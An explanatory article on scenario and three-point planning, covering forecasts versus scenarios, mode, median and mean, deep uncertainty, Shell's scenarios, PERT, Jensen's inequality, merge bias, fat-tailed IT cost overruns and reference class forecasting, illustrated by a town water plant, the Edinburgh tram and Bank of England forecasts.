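# Planning with worst, best and central cases: how to set them, act on them and revise them

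## Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

Planning with worst, best and central cases is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. The planner describes three ways things could turn out, one bad, one good and one in between, and asks how each available plan would fare in all three. Central banks, engineers, stock analysts and town councils all do some version of this. The names "worst" and "best" are loose, because the actual outcome can nearly always be worse than the worst case described. More careful planners speak of a pessimistic case and an optimistic case, which lie a stated distance on either side of a central baseline case.

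### Forecast, projection, scenario

Suppose a town council asks its engineer how much water the town will need in ten years. The answer "100 units" is a forecast, which anyone can check when the ten years are up. The answer "100 units, if the price of water doesn't change and no big factory opens" is a conditional projection, which is a forecast of what follows if certain inputs take an assumed path. If a factory does open, a different level of demand doesn't make the projection wrong. A scenario is a description of one possible future that follows from stated assumptions, with or without a probability. In one scenario for the town, a food-processing plant opens in the fourth year, its workers bring their families, a run of dry summers follows and demand reaches 160 units. The factory, the newcomers and the weather are the drivers, the uncertain inputs that move the outcome.

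People often confuse the terms prediction, forecast, projection and scenario. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) notes that even scholars of the subject admit to confusion about what a scenario is. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* offers the most usable distinction, ranking the terms by how much confidence the speaker claims. The speaker claims the most for a prediction or forecast, less for a projection and the least for a scenario. Even a scenario must still be likely enough to deserve busy people's time. Scenarios also tend to describe several features of the future in a consistent way, leave out detail that would distract from the broad pattern, and come in sets, most often of three or four.

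Whether numbers are labelled a forecast or a scenario matters when somebody later checks them. The US government's energy statistics agency publishes long-range "projections" of energy supply and demand and insists that they are not predictions. Legal Planet's *Scenarios* (2018), a post on an environmental law blog, says they have a lousy record as predictions and argues that they are better understood as business-as-usual scenarios. They assume no change in policy or technology and leave out oil boycotts and revolutions, though everyone knows that something of the kind will happen within ten or twenty years. That reading is fair to the agency, but it should worry anyone who uses the projections to decide how large a power station to build.

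### Mode, median and mean

A point estimate is a single number for an uncertain quantity, and there is more than one honest way to choose it. For example, a town might have finished a hundred pipe-laying jobs, of which fifteen took 8 weeks, thirty took 10, twenty-five took 12, fifteen took 16, ten took 24 and five took 40.

The mode, or most likely value, is 10 weeks, where the stack is tallest. The median, the value with equal chances above and below, is 12 weeks, because the fiftieth and fifty-first blocks from the left both stand there. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is 14 weeks, the point where the plank would balance. Only five jobs took 40 weeks, but they took so much longer than most that they raise the mean noticeably. A percentile is the value below which a given share of the possible outcomes lies. Eighty-five of the jobs took less than 20 weeks, so 20 weeks can serve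 as the 85th percentile.

The job durations are skewed, with a long tail on one side only. No job takes less than 8 weeks, while a few take most of a year. Costs and delays often follow this pattern. Three engineers could study the same jobs and correctly report 10, 12 and 14 weeks as "the estimate", because one gave the mode, another the median and the third the mean. So whoever names a central case has to say whether it is one of these or only a reasonable reference point.

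### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A town that has done a job a hundred times can use that record to forecast the next one, but many decisions have no such record. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes spread over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. Forecasters now call such a group a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but pooling thousands of houses removes most of the uncertainty about its total losses. With uncertainty in Knight's sense, nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. His best example was people's ordinary opinions about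 how things will go, which he thought guide most of what they do.

Knight did not rule out putting odds on one-off events. He wrote that someone who faces a single isolated case turns the strength of an opinion into odds anyway and feels about it as about any other probability, so whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He also saw that one can group a single person's judgements, and that the errors in them tend to partly cancel out. Forecasters now do something similar when they check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities or ranges and how often outcomes bear them out. Planners still disagree about whether a scenario should carry a probability, and both sides can find support in Knight's chapter.

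Knight's distinction is about the odds. People who plan for a distant future may be ignorant of more than that, and they may also disagree. At the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

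- the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
- how to value the outcomes

In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel attributes such uncertainty to the inherent limits on predicting complex systems, to the parties' different views of the problem, and to the way these systems keep changing, so that nobody understands them completely. A town planning a water plant can face all of these difficulties. The engineer thinks a higher price would curb demand, but a colleague doubts it. Nobody has good figures on how likely the factory is to come, and the council disagrees about how bad a summer of hosepipe bans would be.

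In the definition of deep uncertainty, disagreement matters as much as ignorance. A single decision-maker might become confident in one set of probabilities, but climate policy has many decision-makers with different interests. Lempert and colleagues, who use it as an illustration, expected each side to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. They thought scientists might agree on a distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, well enough to convince any reasonable party, but they saw no such prospect for the chance that new technology will make it much cheaper to cut emissions. One problem can therefore contain both ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. They proposed looking for robust plans, which perform acceptably in every scenario considered, though perhaps best in none.

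### From RAND to Shell

Scenarios grew out of war games, which the Prussians turned into a formal method for training officers in the 19th century. In the 1940s and 1950s analysts, chiefly at RAND, adapted such games to the international crises of the nuclear age. A scenario was a sketch of a difficult but plausible situation that the players had to respond to. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program traces the word to film and theatre, where it means an outline with just enough plot and character to work from. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, reported that people in defence mostly used the word for the events that lead up to a crisis.

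Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, combined detailed numerical forecasts with imaginary accounts by people living in the future. He called these accounts scenarios. Lempert and colleagues repeat a story that he adopted the word when the nearby Hollywood studios dropped it in favour of "screenplay". According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, his scenarios of nuclear war included both casualty estimates and descriptions of how ordinary survivors would live and rebuild.

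Wack (1985) describes in *Scenarios* how Royal Dutch/Shell took the method into business. From 1965 the oil company used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that expansion would continue. Six years was too short for an industry with long lead times between deciding on an action and its taking effect, and studies with a longer horizon suggested that the expansion could not go on. Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and tried applying it to France. He built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. Wack found that the scenarios were of little help, because combining obvious uncertainties yielded only obvious strategies that contradicted one another.

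A later set of scenarios for the whole group had the same problem. It had a surprise-free scenario, one in which the oil-producing states tripled their tax take, one with half the economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power replaced some oil. Shell's top managers were used to uncertainty from exploratory drilling, but they saw nothing in these scenarios that they could act on. The planners then studied the producing countries one by one. They concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money from pumping them, which made a large rise in the oil price look almost inevitable. In September 1972 they presented this price rise alongside more optimistic scenarios that were designed to look implausible. One of these needed three miracles at once, the first being that explorers would find enough oil in every province, when Shell's own staff gave each province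 only a 30 per cent chance. The planners expected the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

The success was only partial, since by Wack's own count no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) report in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that support from senior leaders was not enough, and that the method took root only with training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world rather than to predict events. In 1973 his team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late, to gauge how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. Decision theory also uses "regret" as a technical term, for how much worse an action turns out than the best action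 for the scenario that occurred.

### The quarrel over best, worst and status quo

Engineers and budget officers came to use three cases for a different and more modest purpose. They had to estimate a single number, such as a cost or a duration, and gave low, likely and high figures to show how far off the estimate might be. The US Navy's Polaris missile programme turned this practice into a formula in the late 1950s. Planners using its scheduling method, PERT, estimated an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b* for each task, and took (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6 as the expected time. Stock analysts do something similar when they publish bull, bear and base cases.

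Scenario planners of Shell's school tend to disapprove of planning with best, worst and central cases. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a practitioners' guide, says that what companies call scenario planning often turns out to be just a best case, a worst case and the status quo, which is not what the method was intended to be. It adds that the world does not evolve in strictly positive or negative ways. Wack had made the same complaint about scenarios that put oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because they attach numbers to an uncertainty everyone can already see without helping the manager understand what drives it. Foresight for Development does not count high, middle and low projections as scenarios at all. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* warns against any set that runs along a single line from good to bad. It also says that people shown three scenarios always pick the middle one,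 though this is a consultant's impression from 25 years of practice, not a measurement. Lempert and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, and they would have a computer generate hundreds or even millions.

All three cases can also miss what actually happens. In the Long Now Foundation's *Scenario Planning for the Long Term*, the futurist Peter Schwartz recalls a meeting on Mexico that produced a good scenario, a better one and a best one. Two weeks later the peso collapsed. Schwartz blames the lack of diversity among the participants. That seems right, because the number of scenarios was not the problem.

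Planners still use worst, best and central cases, for decent reasons. When a decision depends on one number, such as the size of a plant or the total of a budget, cases that vary along one line are often what planners need. People also have limited attention. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) lists optimistic, pessimistic and neutral sets among the designs in use, and notes a common recommendation of at most three to five scenarios, to avoid confusion. Decision-makers want to know what the analyst expects, too, and McKinsey insists on a base or central case despite its warnings. Wack kept the surprise-free scenario in his package, although it rarely comes true, because managers who find nothing familiar in a set are likely to reject all of it.

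There is some evidence that several cases are better than one. INSEAD Knowledge's *Thinking scenarios improves forecasts* reports that stock analysts who valued firms under several scenarios forecast more accurately and with less of their usual optimism. But the data are valuations the analysts had issued in their normal work, so those who used several scenarios may have been more careful to begin with. Explaining the chain of events that would produce each of the three figures would resolve much of the planners' complaint.

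### A town and its water plant

The town's council must decide how large a water plant to build. Its engineer has made three estimates of demand in ten years' time and given each a probability. These probabilities are tentative because they rest on little more than a guess about the factory.

| Case | Demand in ten years (units) | Tentative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 80 | 25% |
| Central (the mode) | 100 | 50% |
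| Pessimistic | 160 | 25% |

High demand is the pessimistic case here because the council judges outcomes by cost, and a town that uses more water costs more to serve. A councillor who wants growth might call high demand the optimistic case.

Each unit of capacity costs 1 in local currency, and each unit of demand that the plant cannot meet costs 3 in tankered water and lost business. The council can choose a permanent size today, or it can build 100 units now, pay 5 to reserve a site, and add 60 units later at 1.2 each if demand requires them.

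## Why a plan built on one number goes wrong

The engineer could tell the council "100 units", and the council could build a plant of that size and write its budget around it. Many planners work this way. Even if 100 is an honest estimate, the budget will probably be wrong, and such errors usually leave a plan with too little money and too little time. They have several causes, which can all affect the same plan.

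### The most likely value is not the average

A demand of 100 units is the most likely of the town's three outcomes, but the mean is higher:

0.25 × 80 + 0.50 × 100 + 0.25 × 160 = 110

The optimistic and pessimistic cases are equally probable, but they don't cancel out, because the optimistic case is 20 units below the central case and the pessimistic case is 60 above it. If the town bought all its water from a neighbour at 1 per unit instead of building anything, the most likely bill would be 100, but a treasurer who budgeted that amount would be short by 10 on average.

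The mean demand of 110 is useful even though it isn't one of the three cases and the town will live through only one future. Nobody has to believe that demand will be 110. The mean weights the factory's extra demand by its probability, whereas the mode gives it no weight and would stay at 100 even if the pessimistic case were 300 units.

The mistake is easy to make because "expected" ordinarily means most likely, but in statistics the expected value is the mean. Readers confuse the two, as many did with AI 2027, a scenario of AI development, when they took its most likely path for the mean.

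### The result at the average is not the average result

Replacing 100 with 110 corrects the demand forecast, but the council also wants to know what a 100-unit plant will cost, including the expense of bringing in water by tanker and the business lost if the plant turns out to be too small.

| Demand | Cost of capacity | Cost of shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (optimistic) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
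| 100 (central) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 110 (the mean) | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| 160 (pessimistic) | 100 | 180 | 280 |

An engineer who works from central demand will report a cost of 100, and one who works from mean demand will report 130. The average cost over the three cases is higher than either:

0.25 × 100 + 0.50 × 100 + 0.25 × 280 = 145

The extra 15 arises because costs rise with a shortage but stop falling once the shortage has gone. Compared with a demand of 110, the central and optimistic cases each save only 30, while the pessimistic case adds 150, so on average the savings don't offset the added cost. Building for the mean doesn't help either. A plant of 110 units costs 147.5 on average, although it would cost only 110 if demand were exactly at the mean.

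The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen proved in 1906. If *f* is convex, meaning that its graph is straight or bends upwards, then the average of *f*(*X*) is at least as large as *f* of the average of *X*. The two are equal when *f* is a straight line over the values *X* can take. If the graph bends downwards, the inequality reverses. Sales follow a graph of this second kind, because a plant of 100 units can never sell more than 100. It sells 80, 100 or 100 units in the three cases and 95 on average, which is less than the 100 it would sell if demand equalled its mean of 110. The same uncertainty therefore raises the town's average costs and lowers its average sales.

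In *The Flaw of Averages* (2002), Sam Savage explained to managers, without the mathematics, that plans based on average conditions usually go wrong. He imagines a drug company that sells a perishable antibiotic. The product manager offers a distribution of monthly demand, but the boss insists on one number, so the company stocks the average of 5,000 units. In a slow month some of the stock may spoil, and in a busy month the company runs out. An inventory budget that assumes demand of exactly 5,000 includes neither loss. In *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (2026), Savage blames Jensen's inequality for projects that run late, exceed their budgets and earn less than projected.

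In the summer of 1994, officials in Orange County, California, described the county's investments optimistically because they assumed that interest rates would stay low. Savage writes that the known range of interest rates implied a 5 per cent chance of losing $1 billion or more. The county lost that much and became insolvent, though one loss isn't enough to tell whether 5 per cent was the right figure.

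The other case is the Red River flood of 1997. Officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned for a crest of 49 feet, a figure that Savage describes as an average. Flood damage rises sharply once water tops a dike, so a river that does little harm just below the top can fill a town if it rises slightly higher. Savage says only that the river passed 50 feet. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, it reached 54.35 feet at East Grand Forks, across the river. The agency's forecasters had raised their figure from 50 to 54 feet between 14 and 18 April, in steps of half a foot to a foot. Its survey of the disaster put the damage around the two towns at $3.6 billion.

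The Grand Forks forecast was off by more than five feet, so it was inaccurate as well as badly used. At the other points on the river the crest came within a foot or two of the outlook, so a range based on errors of that size would still have been too narrow for Grand Forks. But it would have shown officials that the river could rise above 49 feet. The survey team asked for better ways to estimate and convey uncertainty, and a later review, *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, also lists poor handling of forecast uncertainty among the failures.

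### Adding up most likely values

Most budgets and schedules are sums. Suppose that building the plant involves twenty similar tasks, one after another, and that each takes 10 days if all goes well, 12 days most likely and 26 days if it goes badly. A planner who adds up the most likely times will promise the plant in 240 days. PERT, the US Navy's scheduling method, gives a different figure for each task:

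(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6 = (10 + 48 + 26)/6 = 14 days

Twenty such tasks take 280 days on average. The planner has made the same small error twenty times, and the errors add up because they are all in the same direction.

The chance of finishing within the promised 240 days depends on whether the tasks tend to run early or late together. PERT sets the standard deviation of a task, a measure of its typical distance from the mean, at (*b* − *a*)/6, or about 2.7 days here. If the tasks are independent, their early and late finishes partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only about 12 days. The promised date is then more than three standard deviations earlier than the average, and the chance of meeting it is well under one in a thousand. If the tasks all run early or late together, perhaps because one contractor does them all, nothing cancels and the chance rises to roughly one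 in four. The average is 280 days in both cases. Adding up the pessimistic times wouldn't fix the plan, because the total of 520 days assumes that every task goes as badly as possible.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, works through a similar sum for 32 unmanned aircraft in *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*. Estimators give a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven elements. The most likely costs add up to $77 million per aircraft, or $2.47 billion for all of them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a cost for each element at random from its range, adds up the costs and repeats this thousands of times. The total is $2.47 billion or less in only about 15 per cent of the runs. The median is $2.61 billion, and a manager who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget needs $2.79 billion.

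The software most likely costs $35.5 million per aircraft, but might cost $3 million less or $17 million more. If every element has a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line to the most likely value and then falls in a straight line, software accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap between the sum of the most likely costs and the mean. The real gap may be wider, because the ranges experts give cover only 60 to 85 per cent of the possible outcomes, according to GAO.

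### What the three-point formula assumes

The formula depends on a particular shape. PERT's designers supposed that task times follow a beta distribution, a family of curves that lie between two fixed limits and can lean to either side. *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, a textbook chapter, gives the mean of such a curve, which one can write as

(*a* + *s* × *m* + *b*)/(*s* + 2)

where *s* is the sum of the two numbers that fix the curve's shape. PERT's formula is the case where *s* equals 4. Nothing in the three estimates themselves picks out that value. With *s* equal to 2 the same task takes 15 days on average, and with *s* equal to 1 it takes 16, which is also the mean of a triangular distribution. The twenty tasks then take anything from 280 to 320 days, depending on a choice that most users don't know they have made.

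*Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959) was the first published description of PERT. Clark (1962), who co-wrote it, conceded in *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* that the analytic details confused many analysts, who kept asking for an explanation. Grubbs (1962) showed in *Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics or 'Picking on PERT'* that the formulas for the mean and variance hold only under rather restrictive conditions.

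The formula's inputs are also a problem, because it needs the shortest and longest possible times and past records rarely show either. *Advanced Scheduling Techniques* says that planners often use a short time that the task has a one in twenty chance of beating and a long time that it has a one in twenty chance of exceeding. This is sensible, but putting these less extreme times into the original formula understates the spread and, for tasks with a long right tail, the mean. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* offers other formulas that also need only three points. Given accurate inputs, they estimate the mean and variance of beta distributions several orders of magnitude more accurately than the original formula, and they use probabilities that people can judge more reliably.

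In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec calculated how large the formula's errors could be. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978) reports these errors as up to 33 per cent for the mean and 17 per cent for the standard deviation in extreme cases, and less than 5 or 10 per cent in realistic ones. Using 12 days instead of 14 is an error of about 14 per cent, so the formula usually improves on the habit it replaces.

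It is harder to say whether the curve fits real tasks. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) complained that more than half a century after PERT appeared, project scheduling still had no system with calibrated and validated distributions that didn't demand complex input from users. In January 2026 Paul Giammalvo urged project managers to stop using the formula because no results showed that it worked, and Smith (2026) replied the next month with *In Defense of PERT-PLUS*. Giammalvo has a point about the evidence, but the case for moving from the mode towards the mean rests on arithmetic, so it would hold even without the beta distribution.

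### Tasks that run side by side

So far the tasks have followed one another. Now suppose that ten crews work at the same time and the plant can't open until all of them have finished. If each crew independently has an even chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are on time is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Every crew leader can truthfully report an even chance, yet the opening date is almost certain to slip. For the plant to have an even chance of opening on time, each crew would need about a 93 per cent chance of finishing on time.

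Schedulers call this merge bias. In a milder example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two paths that each have a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time have a 36 per cent chance of meeting their joint milestone, and three have a 22 per cent chance. The paper also describes a real schedule, for a US Coast Guard cutter, which had 3,920 activities left in early 2011. The programme's latest management review had identified only one risk. The milestone that most worried the shipbuilder was already five days behind and had 57 activities leading into it. If those activities had been independent, each with a 99 per cent chance of being on time, the milestone would have had a 56 per cent chance of being on time.

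The average opening date is also later than the average durations suggest. Say the plant needs both pumps and a pipeline, and each independently takes either 10 or 20 weeks with equal chances, for an average of 15. The plant opens after 10 weeks only if both are quick, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it opens after 20, because finishing one early doesn't help if the other is late. On average it opens after 17.5 weeks. This is Jensen's inequality again, because the later of two finishing times is a convex function of them.

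Ordinary PERT misses this effect because it considers only the path that is longest on average, although another path may well turn out longer. Sullivan and Hayya say the resulting bias is always optimistic, and cite an example in which it reached 172 per cent. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* simulated simple examples from two well-regarded textbooks and found errors serious enough to cast doubt on whether PERT's estimates of project duration are useful at all.

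Monte Carlo simulation handles the arithmetic by repeatedly drawing a duration for every task and finding the longest path. It can also record how often each task lies on that path, so a manager knows which tasks to watch. When Sullivan and Hayya were writing, the main objection to simulation was the cost of computer time, but that objection disappeared long ago.

The 1 in 1,024 figure assumes that the crews' delays are independent. If a wet spring would delay all ten crews and a dry one would delay none, the chance of opening on time is close to one half. A shared cause of delay makes it more likely that tasks run in parallel will all finish on time, but it widens the range of possible totals for tasks run in sequence. A planner therefore has to ask what the tasks have in common before trusting either calculation.

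### Fat tails

All these corrections rely on a mean that a planner can estimate, and for some kinds of project even that is doubtful. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014 at a total cost of $56.5 billion. About half came from 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached, and the other half came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of the projects.

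| Actual cost ÷ estimated cost | |
|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 |
| Mean | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation | 8.5 |
| Largest | 280.4 |

The median is surprising because earlier studies had found overruns to be more common than underruns, whereas here they were about equally frequent. The estimators had usually presented their figures as the most likely cost, and by that standard they did well. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority went very badly wrong. Checking only whether the typical estimate was accurate would not have revealed this problem.

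Above a ratio of 2.0 the researchers fitted a power law, a curve on which large values become rarer only slowly. The density is proportional to *x* to the power −2.3, where *x* is the ratio, so the chance of exceeding a given ratio is proportional to *x* to the power −1.3. On that curve, about 41 per cent of the projects that cost at least twice their estimate would cost at least four times the estimate, and about 41 per cent of those would cost at least eight times the estimate. About one in eight of the projects that at least doubled would reach ten times the estimate. If overruns followed a bell curve, a smaller share of projects would reach each further doubling, and extreme overruns would soon be almost impossible.

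A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but infinite variance, so a standard deviation computed from past projects is of little use for predicting the spread of future ones. For cut-off points between about 7 and 19, the fitted exponent dropped below 2, which makes the mean infinite too, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average cost overrun for IT projects doesn't exist.

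That goes further than the data require. The sample has an average of 1.8, and no project can cost an infinite amount, because funding eventually stops. The claim is about what would happen if the curve continued for ever, and it rests on only part of the far tail, where there are relatively few projects. The choice of curve is also somewhat debatable. The power law passed the researchers' tests, and a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail, failed them. But an earlier study of 106 software projects at one company found that a lognormal curve fitted their delays. In the new data, too, delays had a thinner tail than costs.

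On either curve, an average from a short record is nearly always too low, until an extreme overrun makes it far too high. If a firm has fifty past projects that all came in on budget, its average ratio is 1.0, and one more project like the worst in the sample would raise it to about 6.5. That project was a small piece of workflow software budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, but the tails looked much the same for small, medium and large projects. On the fitted curve, the largest overrun a firm should expect to see grows roughly sixfold when its record grows tenfold. Reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on the record of similar past projects, therefore needs a long record here. Even this sample may understate overruns, because it leaves out cancelled projects and firms that don't track their costs.

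Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that IT costs behave like this because the parts of a system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. They simulated projects of 300 components, most with few or no connections and two with many. They let one random component overrun and passed the overrun along the connections. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. This shows that such a mechanism could produce the pattern, but the researchers chose the connections and the maximum overrun themselves, and they say they haven't tested the explanation on real projects.

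### When one number is good enough

Small decisions, such as ordering stationery, don't need a simulation. A single number also works well when costs are close to linear, provided that number is the mean. The town that buys water from its neighbour at 1 per unit will pay 110 on average, exactly the bill at mean demand, however widely demand varies. Real systems are almost never linear, as a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare points out, because capacity comes in steps, prices change and large plants are cheaper per unit, but many are close enough to linear over the range that matters.

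A small spread between the cases also reduces the error. If the town's three cases were 95, 100 and 105 units, a plant of 100 would cost 103.75 on average instead of the 100 that a single estimate suggests, a difference few councils would worry about. When costs curve smoothly, the error is roughly half the curvature times the variance, so halving the spread cuts it to a quarter. The error shrinks more slowly when the estimate falls at a sharp corner in the costs, such as the point where the plant runs out of capacity.

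The third condition is that mistakes are easy to correct. A waterworks manager who orders too little chlorine this month can order more next week, so last month's average is a good guide. The condition isn't met when the manager is choosing the size of a plant that would take years to extend.

The clearest sign that a plan rests on one number is a total with no range, which GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* calls insufficient for making good decisions. Other signs are an "expected" cost that could be a mode or a mean, a total that is exactly the sum of the most likely item costs, and an opening date that depends on many crews but leaves no slack. A plan with a contingency can still rest on one number. The IT estimates often included a contingency of up to 15 per cent, which is little use when a project costs ten times its estimate.

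A planner can also do a quick test without probabilities by raising and lowering the main input by the same amount and comparing the results. For the town's plant of 100 units, a demand of 120 adds 60 to the cost, while a demand of 80 saves nothing. When a change in one direction adds more to the cost than the opposite change saves, the single-number cost estimate is probably too low.

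## Setting the central case

Planners usually set the worst and best cases relative to the central case, so an error in the central case shifts all three. To set the central case, they decide what "central" means, look up how similar situations turned out, adjust for how the current one differs, and write down the assumptions behind the figure.

### What "central" means

The town's engineer could defend using either the mode, 100 units, or the mean, 110, as the central figure for demand. The engineer should record which one was used next to the number, because a colleague who opens the file in five years can't tell from the figure alone.

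The Bank of England, which forecasts UK inflation every quarter, switched its central forecast from the mean to the mode in the early 2000s, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). For a long time the Bank also called the forecast the "best collective judgement" of its Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request and pointed out in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024) that nobody had defined the phrase.

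The Bank now describes the forecast as a projection that a majority of the committee accepts as a "reasonable baseline". This claim is weaker but more accurate, because the forecast takes its future interest rates and energy prices from financial markets, and the committee may not believe either.

### Starting from similar cases

The engineer could forecast demand by counting the planned houses, estimating how much water each will use and adding up the amounts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view, because it uses only information about the case in hand. They argued in 1979 that people who take it tend to underestimate costs, times and risks. To take the outside view, the engineer would set the details aside at first and look at how similar cases turned out. Those outcomes already include the effects of setbacks that nobody foresaw.

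Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes its first use on a real project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The city later commissioned another such forecast for an extension of its tram to Newhaven. The consultants followed three steps from official UK guidance of 2004:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
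2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed, normally from at least ten projects.
3. Decide where in the distribution the new project belongs.

Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the for York Place to Newhaven Project* started with 152 light rail projects from around the world. For each, the consultants compared the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. They kept 89 projects as the reference class, ranked them by overrun and applied the results to Edinburgh's estimate of £164.1 million.

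| Point in the reference class | Cost overrun | Implied cost (£ million) | Implied delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 17% | 192.0 | 2 |
| Mean | 32% | 216.6 | 13 |
| 80th percentile | 57% | 257.6 | 18 |
| 95th percentile | 104% | 334.8 | 42 |

The council had already set aside £43.2 million for risk, about 26 per cent of the estimate, which brought the budget to £207.3 million. Of the 89 past projects, 61 per cent had stayed within a margin of that size. The budget was therefore more likely than not to be enough, but it was about £9 million below the mean outcome. The gap between median and mean is even wider for the schedule, where the median is 2 months and the mean is 13.

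### Adjusting for this case

The consultants then asked whether the extension was less risky than the other projects in its class. They found four common causes of overruns: unfinished designs, late additions such as extra stations, bad surprises underground and slow procurement. The project team had taken steps to reduce each risk. For example, the design was well advanced, and the city had already moved some of the buried pipes and cables when it built the first tram line.

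Oxford Global Project concluded that the extension might be less risky than its class, but didn't quantify the difference and left the budget at about the 60th percentile. This was sensible because, according to the official guidance, adjusting for such differences relies partly on intuition and can reintroduce optimism. That had happened with Edinburgh's first tram, where the risk planning assumed, among other things, that contractors would finish moving the pipes and cables on schedule. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21* concludes that the strategy behind these assumptions had no effect because nobody carried it out. A planner should therefore give more credit for precautions already taken than for promised ones.

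Adjustments can also count the same thing twice. Suppose the town uses 90 units of water today, and demand in twenty comparable towns grew by a median of 11 per cent over ten years. The outside view then gives about 100 units. If the council has approved a housing estate that will use 5 units, the engineer would be double counting by raising the figure to 105, because most of the twenty towns built houses too and the 11 per cent already includes estates like this one. A higher figure would be justified only if the town were doing unusually heavy building.

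### Choosing the class is itself a judgement

The usual objection to the method is that every project belongs to many reference classes, and the forecaster chooses which to use. Edinburgh's tram extension could be grouped with other tram projects, other Scottish public works or other projects by the same council. A sceptical councillor could have proposed a class containing only the city's first tram project, which ended in a public inquiry.

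The consultants used statistical tests to decide which projects to include. They found no significant difference in overruns between regions, between long and short lines or between older and newer projects, so they kept all of these. They excluded new lines, which did differ from extensions. For costs, that difference had a p-value of 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in twenty. This is borderline evidence, and including new lines would have raised every figure in the table because they had overrun by more. The main text describes the remaining class as extensions only, but the annex would also allow upgrades of existing lines.

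Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence of no difference, especially with so few projects. The consultants could test only what somebody had recorded. The classes also change as data accumulate. In the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the same firm enlarged the official classes for every type of project.

The objection is right, but it applies more strongly to the inside view, which involves dozens of judgements that nobody writes down. With a reference class, an outsider can dispute the choice of 89 tram projects and redo the calculation. The planner can respond by trying two or three defensible classes and reporting how much the central figure changes. If it changes a lot, past projects can't settle the central case, and the planner should say so. If no class is defensible, the planner faces uncertainty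 in Knight's sense and can offer only a reference point.

### Listing the assumptions

A central case is nearly always a conditional projection, and the town's figure of 100 units is one. The engineer should note the source of each assumption behind the figure, whether anyone believes it, and how much the figure would change if the assumption were wrong. The assumption that no factory opens needs the most attention, because much of the gap between 100 and 160 units depends on it.

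The Bank of England's forecast of August 2021 shows how large an error a wrong assumption can cause. The Bank expected inflation to peak at 4 per cent at the end of that year and then return gradually to its 2 per cent target. Inflation instead averaged 10.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and gas prices had soared. The Bank had based its gas price assumption on market prices, and its figure for the third quarter of 2022 was 77 per cent too low.

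Bank of England staff later estimated where the 8.2 points came from. The last row below is what remains after subtracting their estimates.

| Source of the error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices higher than assumed | about 4 |
| World export prices higher than forecast | nearly 1 |
| Export prices feeding into UK inflation more strongly than the models allow | about 2 |
| Everything else, on balance | about 1 |

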